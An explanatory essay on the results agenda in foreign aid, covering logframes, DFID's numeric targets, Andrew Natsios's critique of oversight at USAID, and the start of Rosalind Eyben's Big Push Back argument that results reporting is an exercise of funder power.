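# The results agenda in foreign aid and its critics: Natsios, the Big Push Back and the politics of evidence

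## How aid donors came to ask for measurable results

Foreign aid is money, goods and expertise that richer countries provide to poorer ones. It pays for emergency relief, for services such as vaccination and schooling, and for slower work on institutions, such as helping a health ministry run its own clinics. Since the 1990s, donor governments have increasingly tied the planning, funding and reporting of aid to results they specify in advance, mostly as numbers. People who work in development call these policies the results agenda. The agencies that figure most in the dispute over it are the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main American aid agency from 1961 to 2025, and the Department for International Development (DFID), which ran most British aid from 1997 to 2020.

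### Who can see what

Taxpayers supply the money for aid, a legislature votes the budget, and a donor agency spends it, often through a contract with a company or a grant to a non-governmental organisation (NGO). The company or NGO may pass part of the money to a local organisation, whose staff do the teaching, nursing or well-digging. The people the programme serves are at the end of this aid chain.

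The people who pay for a domestic public service are largely the people who use it. A parent in Leeds whose child's school has no maths teacher can complain to the head, then to the council, and can vote. A mother in rural Malawi whose clinic has no nurse has no vote in Britain, and the British taxpayer who paid for the nurse will never visit the clinic. News of a failure therefore seldom reaches the people who could withdraw the money. The economist Svensson, in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, describes this as a broken loop of information and accountability. Many officials in both countries share responsibility for making aid work, he writes, yet "no one is really held accountable for outcomes". He thinks most of them are well trained and committed, but that their agencies give them little or no reward for the effects of the programmes they manage.

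Agencies still needed a way to judge their performance, and for a long time they used spending. According to *The cartel of good intentions* (Easterly 2002), aid bureaucracies came to define their output as money disbursed instead of services delivered. They also produced plenty of visible work, such as glossy reports, but did little of the less visible work of checking afterwards whether projects had done any good.

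The National Audit Office (2010), which audits British government spending, found few rigorous assessments of cost-effectiveness when it examined DFID's work on education. One assessment, from Ghana, found that a scheme with flexible timetables, vocational lessons and teachers from the local community was 30 times more cost-effective than traditional schooling. DFID was funding such schemes for children outside the school system but had not considered how far ordinary schools could adopt the same methods. Even if that figure overstates the scheme's advantage, an agency that rarely makes such comparisons could be missing large gains without knowing it.

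Voters also had little information by which to judge aid. Shutt (2016) is a critic of the results agenda and belonged to one of the networks opposing it, but *Towards an Alternative Development Management Paradigm* accepts that Britain adopted numerical targets in response to public scepticism about aid, and that its reporting of results improved afterwards. It also reprints a version of the agenda's principles by the evaluation specialists Jody Kusek and Ray Rist, which begins, "If you do not measure results, you cannot tell success from failure."

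### One project, row by row

Most donors chose the logical framework, or logframe, for this purpose. It is a table that sets out on a page or two what a project will do, what should result and how to check both. In an invented example, a donor gives an NGO £300,000 to train 120 nurses over three years in one rural district, where clinics often give the wrong treatment to children with pneumonia or diarrhoea. A logframe based on DFID's *Guidance on using the revised Logical Framework* (2011) would look roughly like this.

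| Level | Plan | Indicator | Baseline | Milestone, end of year 1 | Target, end of year 3 | Source | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Fewer young children die in the district | Deaths under age five per 1,000 live births | 70 | – | 60 | National household survey, every five years | – |
| Outcome | Sick children get the right treatment | Share of observed consultations that follow the treatment guideline | 35% | 45% | 70% | Observers in clinics, at the start and after years 1 and 3 | Parents bring sick children in early; no epidemic strikes |
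| Output | Nurses know the guideline | Number of nurses who have completed the course | 0 | 40 | 120 | NGO training reports, quarterly | Nurses stay in the district; clinics have drugs |
| Activities | One course a quarter for ten nurses | Courses held | 0 | 4 | 12 | NGO records | – |
| Inputs | Money and staff time | Pounds spent | 0 | 100,000 | 300,000 | NGO accounts | – |

The bottom row holds the inputs, or resources. Activities turn them into outputs, the things the project directly delivers, here trained nurses. The outcome is the resulting change, here better treatment. DFID allowed only one outcome per project and wanted it to identify who would benefit. The impact is a wider, slower change to which the project only contributes. Child deaths in the district also depend on harvests, roads and vaccination, so nobody expects 120 nurses alone to bring the rate down. The rows, read from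 bottom to top, form a results chain, the causal sequence that the designers assume will lead from money to healthier children.

In each row, the indicator is the measure chosen in advance to track progress. DFID told staff to name only what they would measure, so they were to write "under-five mortality" rather than "under-five mortality falls by 5%". The baseline is the indicator's value before work starts. Milestones are the values the project should reach along the way, and the target is the value it should reach by the end.

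The last column matters because each step up the chain depends on conditions outside the project's control. The logframe's logic is "if we deliver the outputs, and if the assumptions hold, then we achieve the outcome". The format's inventors meant planners to test those conditions before spending anything. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), their manual for project managers, gives the example of a rice project that depends on rain. If weather records showed too little rain in eight of the last 20 years, the planners should add irrigation, lower the target or drop the project. In the nurses' case, planners would find out how many nurses had left the district in recent years before booking a trainer.

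Fifteen months into the project, the funder receives its fifth quarterly report. Fifty nurses have completed the course, as planned, at a cost of £125,000, or £2,500 each. The number of nurses trained would be the same even if 20 of them had since taken jobs in the capital and half the clinics had run out of antibiotics. Observers in the clinics would notice, but their next visit is 21 months away, and the national survey of child deaths may not appear until the project has closed.

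Practical Concepts Incorporated, which invented the logframe, warned that planners habitually offered a finished health centre and its newly hired staff as proof of better health services, because buildings and people are easy to see. It told them to count the care itself, such as babies safely delivered. But it also drew a line across the table, just above the outputs. Managers had to answer for producing the outputs and explain any failure to do so. For the level above, they had only to do what a reasonable person would. Practical Concepts drew the line because managers who faced blame for child mortality, over which they had little control, had ended up accepting responsibility for nothing. UK Aid Match's *How to write a logframe* (2016), written for charities that apply to a British government fund, still classes outputs as the level that the implementer controls and is accountable for.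 The rule is fair to managers, but it holds them accountable for outputs, which give little information about patients.

DFID's example is close to the invented one. Its indicator is the number of hospital staff trained in patient-centred care, which rises from four nurses and no doctors to 34 nurses and 25 doctors, with quarterly NGO training reports as one source. The format could also cover quality, at least where somebody was already assessing it. Another output in the same example, worth 30% of the total weight, requires hospitals to improve every year in national assessments of patient-centred care.

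### From an American form to an international rule

In 1969 USAID hired Practical Concepts Incorporated to examine how it evaluated projects. The consultants found three faults. Objectives were vague and had no clear connection to activities. Managers did not know what they were responsible for. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they judged projects by their own ideas of what was good, and the evaluations turned into arguments. The firm responded with the logframe, a grid of four rows and four columns that drew on the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. It was meant to make evaluation useful to the project manager and no longer "a club that threatens him".

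USAID tried the logical framework, or logframe, in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur, 1993) records that the agency required it for technical assistance projects from 1971 and for all its foreign assistance projects from 1974. Canada followed in the mid-1970s. Germany introduced a version with group workshops in 1983 and made it compulsory three years later, and Britain adopted the logframe at about the same time. The World Bank resisted, fearing that a set formula could restrict thinking, but it gave way in the mid-1990s, as did the Swedish agency Sida. *Logical Frameworks* (Gasper, 2000) reports that nearly all aid funders were using the format by then and most required their grantees to use it too. It adds that a planning aid had become a way to demand accountability from recipients and display it to politicians and taxpayers. The format has survived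 several rounds of reform, and the University of Edinburgh (2025) still teaches applicants for research funding to fill in its columns.

A logframe covers a single project, but the results agenda also needed a reason for whole governments to add results up and compare them. Public-sector reforms of the 1980s and 1990s had already accustomed ministries to targets and performance measures borrowed from business. The Millennium Development Goals, which grew out of a United Nations summit in 2000, then gave donors a common list of things to change by 2015, including child mortality and access to clean water. Shutt credits the goals with helping to move attention from inputs and outputs towards outcomes and impacts.

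According to Eyben (2015), in *The Politics of Results and Struggles over Value and Meaning*, talk of results spread quickly through the aid agencies after the 2002 conference on financing for development in Monterrey, Mexico. In 2003 the main donor governments set up a joint body on "managing for development results". In 2005 they and many recipient governments signed the Paris Declaration on aid effectiveness, which made results one of its five principles, along with others such as recipient countries' ownership of their own plans. Shutt points out that the early principles on results, published after a 2004 meeting in Marrakesh, called for managing *for* results rather than *by* results. They attached no penalty to a missed target and encouraged agencies to study why it was missed.

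### DFID's 11 million children

The financial crash of 2008 changed attitudes to aid, in Britain more than in most places. The coalition government that took office in 2010 cut spending at home while promising to raise aid to 0.7% of national income, so it needed to show voters what the money achieved. In the foreword to DFID's *UK aid*, published in March 2011, the prime minister and his deputy promised to stop "sending money off in the hope it will do some good" and to ask for hard numbers. A list of targets for 2015 followed: Britain would save the lives of 50,000 women in pregnancy and childbirth, help 50 million people work their way out of poverty, and secure schooling for 11 million children, which was more than it educated at home, at 2.5% of the domestic cost.

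DFID used new paperwork to apply the targets to individual projects. It had already redesigned its logframe in 2009 to give baselines, milestones and targets their own columns. From January 2011 it required a logframe for every new project except debt relief for the poorest countries. Previously, only projects worth £1 million or more had needed one. Each logframe now belonged to a business case, a document that justified the spending before approval. DFID's *Writing a Business Case* (2011) instructed staff to compare the feasible options with one another and with doing nothing, judge the strength of the evidence for each, and choose the one that achieved most for the money. In Shutt's insider account, country offices offered a quantity of results, business cases divided it among programmes, contractors bid to deliver it, and annual reviews scored every programme against its share.

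DFID generally calculated its headline figure for schooling by taking its share of all government and donor spending on the schools concerned and claiming the same share of the pupils. If it covered 5% of the cost of primary schooling for four million children, it counted 200,000, whether or not any of them would have stayed at home without British money. DFID's tables defined the 50 million people with the means to escape poverty as people with access to financial services. Nine months before the targets appeared, the National Audit Office had cautioned that enrolment was a first step and an insufficient measure, since many pupils dropped out and those who stayed received little teaching. DFID's language later became more careful. Eyben noticed that within about a year it had changed from "securing" schooling to "supporting" children, possibly because of criticism. DFID's final count was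 11.3 million children supported in primary and lower secondary school. It also counted 1.9 million supported to complete primary school, a figure it estimated from the number who entered the last grade.

Few donors went as far. Shutt names DFID as one of three national agencies with standard indicators and an organisation-wide results framework, and contrasts it with Sida, which used a looser framework to assess its contribution to joint work. But donors generally were moving in the same direction. Eyben reports, for example, that the Dutch government required its large international NGOs to combine the work of many partners in many countries into a single global logframe.

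The argument over measurable results began before the British targets came out, and four views have shaped it. Natsios, a former head of USAID, argues in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that the government bodies that monitor and control the agency, which he calls the counter-bureaucracy, have pushed it towards work that is easy to count and away from lasting change in institutions and policy. Eyben and the Big Push Forward, a network of researchers and practitioners she helped to create, hold that results reporting gives funders the power to decide what counts as change and whose knowledge matters. Defenders of measurement reply that without tested evidence nobody can tell which programmes work, and that this ignorance harms the people aid serves as well as the taxpayer. Others, many of whom work for the agencies and NGOs that report results, think staff can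 satisfy the funder and still do good work if they choose indicators well and renegotiate them when circumstances change.

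## Natsios's case against the oversight of US aid

Andrew Natsios ran USAID from 2001 to January 2006, having managed its disaster relief a decade earlier. He wrote his 2010 essay after moving to Georgetown University. It opens with a letter the Duke of Wellington supposedly sent from Spain in 1812. The duke reports that his officers have counted every saddle and tent pole, apologises for some missing raspberry jam, and asks whether London wants him to train clerks or drive out Napoleon, since he cannot do both. Natsios thought USAID's staff were in much the same position.

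### The overseers

William Gormley, a political scientist at Georgetown, used the term counter-bureaucracy in 1996 for lasting agencies whose main job is "to monitor, criticize, and improve the performance of other government agencies". Natsios uses the term more loosely, and also applies it to congressional committees and some long laws.

| Overseer | What it demanded of USAID |
|---|---|
| USAID's Office of Inspector General | Financial audits, criminal investigations, reviews of business systems, and audits of whether programmes met their objectives |
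| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | Much the same, from a separate body of auditors |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president | Performance ratings, monthly spending figures and, in the 1990s, staff cuts |
| State Department's Office of the Director of Foreign Assistance, known as F | Standard indicators, and a yearly operating plan from every country mission |
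| Special inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan | Further audits and evaluations of work in the two war zones |
| Committees of Congress | Information and reports, and spending on purposes that Congress had fixed in advance |
| Defense Department | Control over the overhead rates of contractors and grantees |

Staff also had to follow the 450-page Foreign Assistance Act and the 1,977 pages of the Federal Acquisition Regulations, which govern federal contracts. At one point GAO and two inspectors general were all evaluating the same USAID work with Iraqi institutions. Natsios believes that only the World Bank has comparable layers of oversight and that no European agency comes close, but he gives no figures. He says successive presidents and a dozen congressional committees built the system piece by piece without considering how much the whole system would burden the aid programme. He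 does not accuse the overseers of bad faith.

Natsios thought the overseers of US aid had come to believe that counting everything in a government programme would produce better policy and better management. He gave this belief a mock-medical name, obsessive measurement disorder.

### Wilson's four kinds of agency

Natsios borrows his explanation of the damage from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who taught him at Harvard in 1980 and published *Bureaucracy* in 1989. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

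| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency: the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions | Procedural agency: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces |
| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft agency: the Army Corps of Engineers | Coping agency: police departments, school systems, the State Department |

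Natsios places USAID in the bottom row, as a mixture of craft and coping. Health, family planning and disaster relief are craft work, because officials in Washington cannot watch a vaccinator in a distant village but can count infections and deaths fairly easily. In an emergency, for example, aid officials treat a death rate above one per 10,000 people a day as a crisis. An adviser who spends two years discussing a land law with a ministry is doing coping work, because the conversations happen out of sight and the law may take a decade to make any difference.

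Natsios argues that from the 1990s reformers managed all of USAID as though it were the Social Security Administration, which performs the same tasks in hundreds of offices across a rich and stable country. Wilson had warned that managers of production agencies may neglect whatever is harder to count. Natsios thinks this happened at USAID, and that the neglected work was the more important part.

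Wilson's scheme also limits Natsios's complaint. He accepts that measuring the results of health and relief work is reasonable if managers can see them. He objects to applying the same kind of indicator, on the same annual schedule, to negotiations over laws and institutions.

### From McNamara to the F indicators

Natsios traces the habit of measurement to the Pentagon of the 1960s. Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System there, which the RAND Corporation had designed to focus budget decisions on what programmes produced. In Vietnam, McNamara's staff tracked the war through ratios of enemy deaths. Colin Powell, who served there as a young officer, recalled that McNamara concluded after a 48-hour visit that "every quantitative measurement" showed the Americans winning, though Powell's own unit could seldom find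 the enemy. President Johnson extended the budgeting system to all executive agencies, and McNamara took his methods to the World Bank in 1968. Natsios includes USAID's logframe in this history, but he complains that people who call for tighter control of aid seem unaware that the logframe exists.

An act of 1978 added a legal and financial layer of oversight by creating independent inspectors general across the federal government. They report to Congress as well as to the head of their own department, who cannot dismiss them. Herbert Beckington, a retired Marine Corps general, held the post at USAID from 1977 to 1994. He told the *Washington Post* that white-collar crime was more common at USAID than in downtown Detroit, and employees compared him to J. Edgar Hoover. His investigators once led two senior officers away in handcuffs, and photographs appeared in print. Natsios thinks this did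 more than any other event to turn the staff towards compliance. In 1992 John Glenn, chair of the Senate committee on government affairs, wrote to Beckington that something was "fundamentally wrong" between the inspector general and the agency.

Beckington's auditors typically cited missed deadlines, slow progress and unfinished projects as evidence of waste and mismanagement. Natsios replies that they had discovered "the development process itself". When local people help to design and run a project, they negotiate, change their minds and cause delays, and a ministry that could meet Western deadlines would not need the aid. He has a point, especially since the State Department sometimes set the deadlines for diplomatic reasons. But an agency that can explain any delay as a sign of good practice will find it hard to recognise a failing project.

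Natsios managed disaster relief while Beckington was inspector general. He expected trouble because much of the work took place in civil wars, where money is hard to trace, but Beckington left him alone. Natsios later decided that this was because relief was popular and fast and had visible results. The comparison is informative because the same auditor treated two parts of one agency differently, but it cannot show whether the popularity or the measurable results made the difference.

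The Government Performance and Results Act made performance measurement law in 1993. It required agencies to write strategic plans, annual plans with quantifiable measures of progress, and reports on how far they had succeeded, according to *Government Performance and Results Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Agencies had several years to prepare, but USAID moved much faster because its head, Brian Atwood, was trying to save it. In 1995 the secretary of state proposed absorbing USAID into the State Department. Senator Jesse Helms, who compared aid to throwing money down a "foreign rat hole", supported the idea. Atwood embraced the law because he needed allies in the White House and proof that aid worked.

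Phyllis Dichter-Forbes, the officer who led the redesign, found her model in a bestseller about re-engineering corporations, which the man beside her was reading on a flight to Nepal. The book advised companies to organise everything around the customer. Natsios remarks that the new system's customer was the counter-bureaucracy, when it should have been poor people. Career officers told him that the agency wanted data accurate to within about 1%. Researchers at George Mason University later ranked USAID first among 24 federal agencies for the quality of its compliance, but critics still said that it could not show results. Atwood was proud of the system but told Natsios that by its second year inspectors were using it to shut down programmes. They expected goals every six months for work that might need five or ten years.

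USAID imposed much of the burden on itself because it was politically weak. The law's designers say that it left each agency considerable freedom to choose its indicators, and a former OMB official told Natsios that USAID had taken "a double or triple dose". The view that the law did harm more generally has some outside support, though. Heinrich (2012), in *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, cites Beryl Radin's argument that the act's requirements tightened the constraints on the managers the act was meant to free, and increased distrust between agencies and legislators.

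The redesign also dealt with real problems. Under the old procedures, it could take 27 months to get a consultant or officer into the field after somebody proposed a new idea, and staff worked from more than 46 manuals. Natsios's greater regret is the loss of staff. USAID laid off 404 senior career officers between 1992 and 1996. It had 4,058 permanent American employees in 1980 and 2,200 in 2001, by which time only six engineers and 16 agriculture experts remained. He attributes some of these cuts to the results act, but the act dealt with plans and reports. The pressure to shrink the workforce came from the Clinton administration's wider campaign to "reinvent government".

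Under George W. Bush, OMB added the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). According to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004), it was meant to give officials a consistent way to evaluate federal programmes while drawing up the budget. Reviewers looked at a programme's design, planning and management as well as its results, according to OMB's *Assessing Program Performance*. Natsios says a review generally took two months of field staff's time each year and did nothing to make budgets more rational, because OMB and Congress had already earmarked so much of the money.

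The last layer of oversight came in 2006, just after Natsios left USAID, when the State Department created the F office. Its head was Randall Tobias, a former pharmaceutical executive who had been running PEPFAR, the president's AIDS programme. His staff drew up 400 standard indicators for foreign aid, and by 2010 there were 1,100. Natsios admits that F's databases were useful. They showed at the click of a button what USAID was spending on a programme, which he could not find out so easily when he ran the agency.

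But Tobias also abolished USAID's evaluation centre, whose specialists used to visit projects and interview the people the projects were meant to help. In one study across several Asian countries, they asked hundreds of farmers about the advisers that USAID had trained to visit them. Most said the advice was no use, which a count of farm visits would not have revealed, and USAID ended the programme. Natsios had planned to rebuild the centre, which earlier cuts had weakened.

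### How oversight takes up an officer's time

Suppose an auditor finds that an organisation in Malawi cannot produce receipts for a training course. USAID introduces a new procedure to prevent this from happening again, and every mission has to follow it. An officer who has time in an afternoon for either the new paperwork or a meeting with the finance minister about bank regulation will do the paperwork. Postponing the meeting breaks no rule, but skipping the procedure risks a bad audit, which Natsios says can end a career in the foreign service.

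The procedures accumulate because several authorities compete to control the agency. Wilson quotes Senator Daniel Moynihan's "Iron Law of Emulation", which holds that when Congress or the White House acquires a new means of control, the other soon copies it. Career officers also told Natsios that auditors had a motive to exaggerate waste, because GAO and the inspectors general justified their budgets by the sums they claimed to have saved.

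Ken Schofield, a former mission director in the Philippines, described the resulting year to Natsios in an email. Field staff spend October and November, the first two months of the federal financial year, reviewing past performance. They spend "the next four months (December through April)" on budget requests and plans, and August and September signing contracts and grants. Schofield puts the total at almost eight months, but December through April is five months if both are included, which would make the total nine. Two of these months are spent signing contracts and grants, which any agency that gives out money must do. Reviews and planning dominate the other six or seven, though staff presumably did some other work in them.

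The problem seems to have begun well before the results act. Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer, asked colleagues in 1988 and 1989 how they had divided their time in the field, and concluded that routine requirements took almost all of it. The demands she mentioned included legislation, financial accounts, trouble with contractors and equipment stuck in customs. If she was even roughly right, performance indicators made the shortage of time for development work worse but cannot be its main cause.

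Schofield also went through the specialities of USAID's career staff and estimated that the agency had hired at least a third of them explicitly for compliance duties. He left out the many local nationals who worked for its missions, and including them might have raised the share.

Natsios considers the demand to spend quickly the most destructive, though it had little to do with results. On the first Tuesday of each month, officials from OMB and the National Security Council asked USAID, the State Department and the Pentagon how quickly they were spending money in Iraq and Afghanistan. USAID called this speed the burn rate. An Afghan ministry that helped to design a programme would want to debate it, which would slow the spending, so officers who needed a high burn rate turned to large contractors and NGOs. Some of the officials who pressed for faster spending also wanted cleaner audits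 and more money for local institutions, and Natsios considers these demands incompatible.

A burn rate measures an input, so an overseer who cared about results would have less use for it. Nancy Birdsall, president of the Center for Global Development, which published Natsios's essay, made this argument in her foreword to the first version. "Measure results, not inputs," she wrote, and let recipient countries work out how to achieve them. The revised version, published the same month, does not include the foreword. Natsios tends to treat auditing receipts, tracking spending and measuring results as one disorder, whereas Birdsall thought that measuring results more could reduce the need for auditing and tracking.

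### Eight effects, and a ninth

Natsios describes nine unintended effects of the counter-bureaucracy, several of which concern who receives the money. USAID prefers contractors and large NGOs that already know the federal rules, and it increasingly uses contracts, which require detailed accounts, where it might once have made grants. A $1 million grant to a small NGO costs the agency as much to process as a $20 million contract with an established partner, so an office short of staff has good reason to choose the contract. Compliance officers now make more of these choices, and technical specialists make fewer.

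The ninth effect is a retreat from practices that auditors dislike, including support for local think tanks and universities, and budget support, in which a donor pays money straight into a recipient government's treasury. Budget support made up less than 2% of US aid in 2007. Natsios has doubts about it himself, because in a weak state it can attract looters as oil revenue does. But he thinks half a dozen governments could use it well, and that auditors should not be the ones to decide.

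Natsios reports that accountants, lawyers and procurement officers have taken senior posts at USAID that used to go to development specialists. A colleague told him that lawyers made good mission directors because they knew how far they could insist on sound development practice without getting into legal trouble. Partner organisations have to hire compliance staff too, and USAID pays for them through overheads. Officers also have less time to supervise projects. Natsios considers this the most harmful effect, since the old evaluation centre had usually praised the design of USAID's programmes and criticised how staff carried them out.

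The remaining effects change the programmes themselves. Officers avoid experiments because a failed one can damage a career, even if the idea was good. Projects that deliver countable services crowd out work on institutions and policy. Programmes that once lasted ten years, with a review after five, now have a horizon of one year.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Natsios gives figures for the loss of staff but no source for the fall from ten years to one. The job cuts of the 1990s could also explain some of the effects, because an agency that has lost so many of its own specialists will rely on big contractors even if nobody audits it.

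### Why the countable programmes transform least

Natsios divides USAID's work into delivering goods and services, building institutions, and discussing policy reform with governments and civic leaders. The earlier list rests on a broader claim, which he calls a central principle of development theory, that the most precisely measured programmes transform the least and "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable". He uses transformation to mean lasting change in institutions and policy that leaves a country able to run its own services after the aid ends.

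Natsios gives two main reasons. An NGO that immunises children controls most of what it needs to succeed and can count the children. If the donor instead trains and equips the health ministry to immunise them, success depends on ministers and officials who may have other priorities. Institutions are also slow to form, and nobody can tell whether one will survive without aid until the aid stops.

His fullest example is schools in Afghanistan. When tribal chiefs allied with the United States asked for schools, the American military built them quickly. USAID's schools took longer because it first consulted the community, got the education ministry to approve the site and helped the ministry plan for teachers and running costs. The Pentagon wanted to judge the education programme by the number of buildings, while USAID wanted to count pupils, the proportion of girls, textbooks, and trained teachers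 who were being paid and coming to work. According to an email from a USAID officer who had worked with the military, the ministry often failed to staff the military's schools, and local people were angry that the buildings were used for other purposes. Natsios concedes that even USAID's measures did not show whether the children were learning or whether the ministry could keep the schools going.

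Natsios also blames the decline in USAID scholarships on demands for outcome data that scholarships cannot produce quickly. In the 1980s USAID gave 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships to officials and others from developing countries, and its officers told him that no other kind of programme had been as successful. By 2010 it awarded fewer than 1,000 a year. The size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier figure may not be annual.

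Natsios presents the thesis as settled and cites no study that establishes it. He cites one study of 20 years of US spending on democracy and governance, which found measurable benefits that sometimes took years to appear. That fits the more modest claim that institutional work is hard to measure *quickly*.

His ranking of aid also depends on a value judgement. He writes that an education ministry reaching half of a Millennium Development Goal under its own leadership would matter far more than foreign organisations reaching all of it. That may be right over 30 years, but reaching only half the goal would leave many more children out of school in the meantime, and Natsios does not say how he weighs those children against a stronger ministry.

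### What he wanted instead

"Oversight is essential", Natsios writes, and he grants that Beckington was right about the risks of spending money in countries with weak institutions. He would keep the inspector general's financial audits, criminal investigations and reviews of business systems. But he would abolish the inspector general's audits of programme results, at least for USAID, along with PART, F's indicators and GAO's programme evaluations.

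In their place he proposes field evaluations like those the old centre carried out, in which teams would interview the intended beneficiaries in several countries. The evaluators would be development specialists, based in the inspector general's office to keep them independent. He would therefore entrust the most important judgement about aid to part of the counter-bureaucracy, once it had hired these specialists. Service delivery, institution building and policy reform would each be evaluated by different methods. USAID would negotiate exemptions from numerical measures for work such as scholarships, think tanks and conflict prevention, and would receive money to develop better indicators where they might be useful.

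Natsios also proposes changes to rules and incentives. Congress would simplify the contracting rules for local organisations, and overseers would seldom judge a programme by its burn rate, the speed at which it spends its money. When the real reason for aid to places such as Pakistan and Yemen was political, they would judge it by that purpose. Politicians would get a few simple figures to defend aid to voters, and professionals would get detailed studies. His model for a simple figure comes from obituaries of the plant scientist Norman Borlaug, which claimed that Borlaug's work had saved 300 million lives. Nobody could have reported such a number until decades after the work began.

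Natsios's most radical proposal would keep an officer in the country from the design of a project to its end, then base the officer's promotion and bonus on an evaluation of the project. This would reward officers for what their projects achieved, but it could also bring back the caution he complains about, since they would have a strong motive to choose projects likely to succeed within a single posting. He asks evaluators to identify factors beyond the officer's control, but that is difficult in the institutional work he most wants to encourage.

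Much of the case rests on testimony. Natsios draws on his own career, on emails from Schofield and on interviews with Atwood, Dichter-Forbes and others who took part in the events. They knew the system well, but most had spent years subject to its controls. He says he found no research on how compliance affects aid programmes, and he asks Congress to commission some. He also wonders whether USAID was spending as much on oversight and control as on aid itself, but he has no figures to answer the question.

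Cate Rogers, on leave from the Australian aid agency, discussed the essay in Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010). She thought it described what the sociologist Robert Merton called goal displacement, in which formal targets become more important than an organisation's real purpose. One reader objected that aid administrators always think they are their own best regulators, though their record is poor, and that Natsios had not said how to measure an institution's capacity. Rogers largely agreed, and replied that USAID's own failures in setting targets and measuring results had helped the counter-bureaucracy gain influence. Another reader thought capacity could be measured, and suggested that malaria programmes look at the number, qualifications and turnover of a ministry's malaria staff as well as the nets they hand out.

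### What became of the remedies

Obama terminated PART, as the Heritage Foundation's *Evidence-Based Fiscal Discipline* reports with regret. Its replacements included a limited set of short-term, high-priority goals (Joyce 2011). These made fewer demands but hardly offered the longer horizon that Natsios had asked for. The results act survived, and Obama signed an updated version in January 2011. In 2025 GAO was still tracking how agencies carried it out, and reported that they were making greater use of performance information in their decisions.

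Natsios had more success with evaluation. In January 2011 USAID adopted a new evaluation policy and admitted how far the practice had declined. Staff had submitted nearly 500 evaluations to its central library in 1994 and about 170 in 2009, while the money they managed had almost tripled. These figures support one of his main points, that as USAID built its system of indicators, it did less of the evaluation that might have explained them.

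The new policy distinguished performance evaluations, which examine how a project went, from impact evaluations, which estimate what changed because of it. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Announces Serious Commitment to Evaluation and Joins 3ie* (2011) welcomed the distinction. Perakis (2011) called the plan to spend 3% of programme funds on evaluation "astonishing" and noted that Ruth Levine, a USAID official, saw a possible tension between the policy's two aims of learning and accountability.

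USAID's Office of Inspector General then audited the evaluation policy. Its *Audit of USAID's Evaluation Policy Implementation* recommended that USAID find out whether 3% was realistic for every unit and allow more flexibility if it was not. It also recommended written guidance on how units should document their evaluation spending and any departures from the policy. More flexibility could have eased the burden on staff, but the documentation gave them more records to keep.

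Evaluation later became more common and more firmly compulsory. The Foreign Aid Transparency and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in July 2016, required the president to issue guidelines on measurable goals, performance metrics and evaluation plans for foreign aid, and required agencies to publish more about their spending. This was close to the opposite of the exemptions Natsios had proposed. The same year, USAID (2016) revised its evaluation rules to make them simpler to apply and to cover more programmes. By October 2020, USAID (2020) required an external evaluation of every activity expected to cost more than $20 million.

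Samantha Power, a later head of USAID, also campaigned against paperwork. Igoe (2023), in *USAID wants to give staff 3 million hours back*, reported that she hoped to free three million hours of staff time within a year by cutting red tape. Her complaint about rules that kept people "chained to desks" resembled Natsios's. USAID's *FY 2023 Localization Progress Report* (2024) listed funding arrangements with lighter compliance burdens and efforts to encourage staff to ask partners for fewer reports. Even so, Ainsworth (2024), in *What's stopping USAID from localizing?*, found that the agency was moving money to local organisations only slowly, after a decade or more of talking about it.

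One obstacle was a shortage of staff. Devex's *The US government's bid to cut red tape for partners* cites Power's figures from 2022, when each contracting officer had nearly 40% more work than in 2015 and the number of officers had fallen by 3%. The other obstacle was the law. Partnership for Public Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* gives the example of organisations that had to redesign their internal processes to meet American government accounting standards before they could compete for awards. Only Congress or OMB could remove such requirements. Natsios had said in 2010 that most of his reforms were beyond USAID's authority, and many of the rules he objected to were still in force when the government closed the agency in 2025.

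## The Big Push Back's case that results reporting is an exercise of power

While Rosalind Eyben was a researcher at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Sussex, a funder told her programme to revise its logframe under new guidance and include the number of policies the programme would influence or help to create. Her programme had just published a paper arguing that policy is a never-ending process of negotiation. Eyben explained this to the official she dealt with, who replied, "Please complete the matrix in accordance with the guidance." She complied by making up a number.

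An NGO that trains nurses can fill in such a box with little trouble because it and the funder agree on what counts as one nurse, but nobody in Eyben's programme could say what counted as one policy. Suppose a health ministry puts a researcher's idea into a draft strategy and drops the idea after an election, but officials in two districts keep using it. The researcher could count that as one policy, two or none.

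Planning gradually became paperwork. The logframe was designed on the assumption that policies were separate things that people could count, which Eyben disputed. The official who received her objection was following instructions, so she had to either supply a figure or refuse the funder. She supplied one, and the programme's plan no longer described its work. Practical Concepts had designed the logframe to bring planners' assumptions into the open, but in this case it hid the assumption that policies could be counted.

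Eyben was angry, and angrier still that she could find no person or department to be angry with. She knew that many of the agency's own staff thought the new requirement distorted programmes like hers, but they seemed as powerless as she was.

The funder had reason to ask its question. Eyben (2008), in *Conceptualising Policy Practices in Researching Pathways of Women's Empowerment*, criticised the "rational-managerial" view of policy, which assumes that planners can change society as they wish. But according to her longer paper of the same title, the research consortium for which she was writing had an explicit commitment to influencing policy. Anyone who pays for such work will want to know which policies it aims to influence and how. The funder learned nothing from an invented number. A fair answer would have been a paragraph that named two laws, the people arguing over them and what the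 researchers hoped to add.

Eyben also quotes Rosario León, who worked between a grassroots consortium and the government donor that funded it. León and her colleagues sometimes spoke openly to donors and found support. At other times they concealed their real objectives and made sure they achieved the outputs in the logframe. Their reports were in a language "quite distinct from the work we were actually doing". A donor in that position has records only of work that mattered little to the people doing it.

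### From a meeting in Sussex to a book

In May 2010 evaluators met in the Netherlands to discuss how to assess aid in complex settings. Eyben and Irene Guijt write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the book that later resulted, that the organisers felt advocates of certain methods had captured the word "rigour". But most participants talked about methods and said little about the shrinking political room for using them, so Eyben and Guijt organised a separate meeting to discuss the politics.

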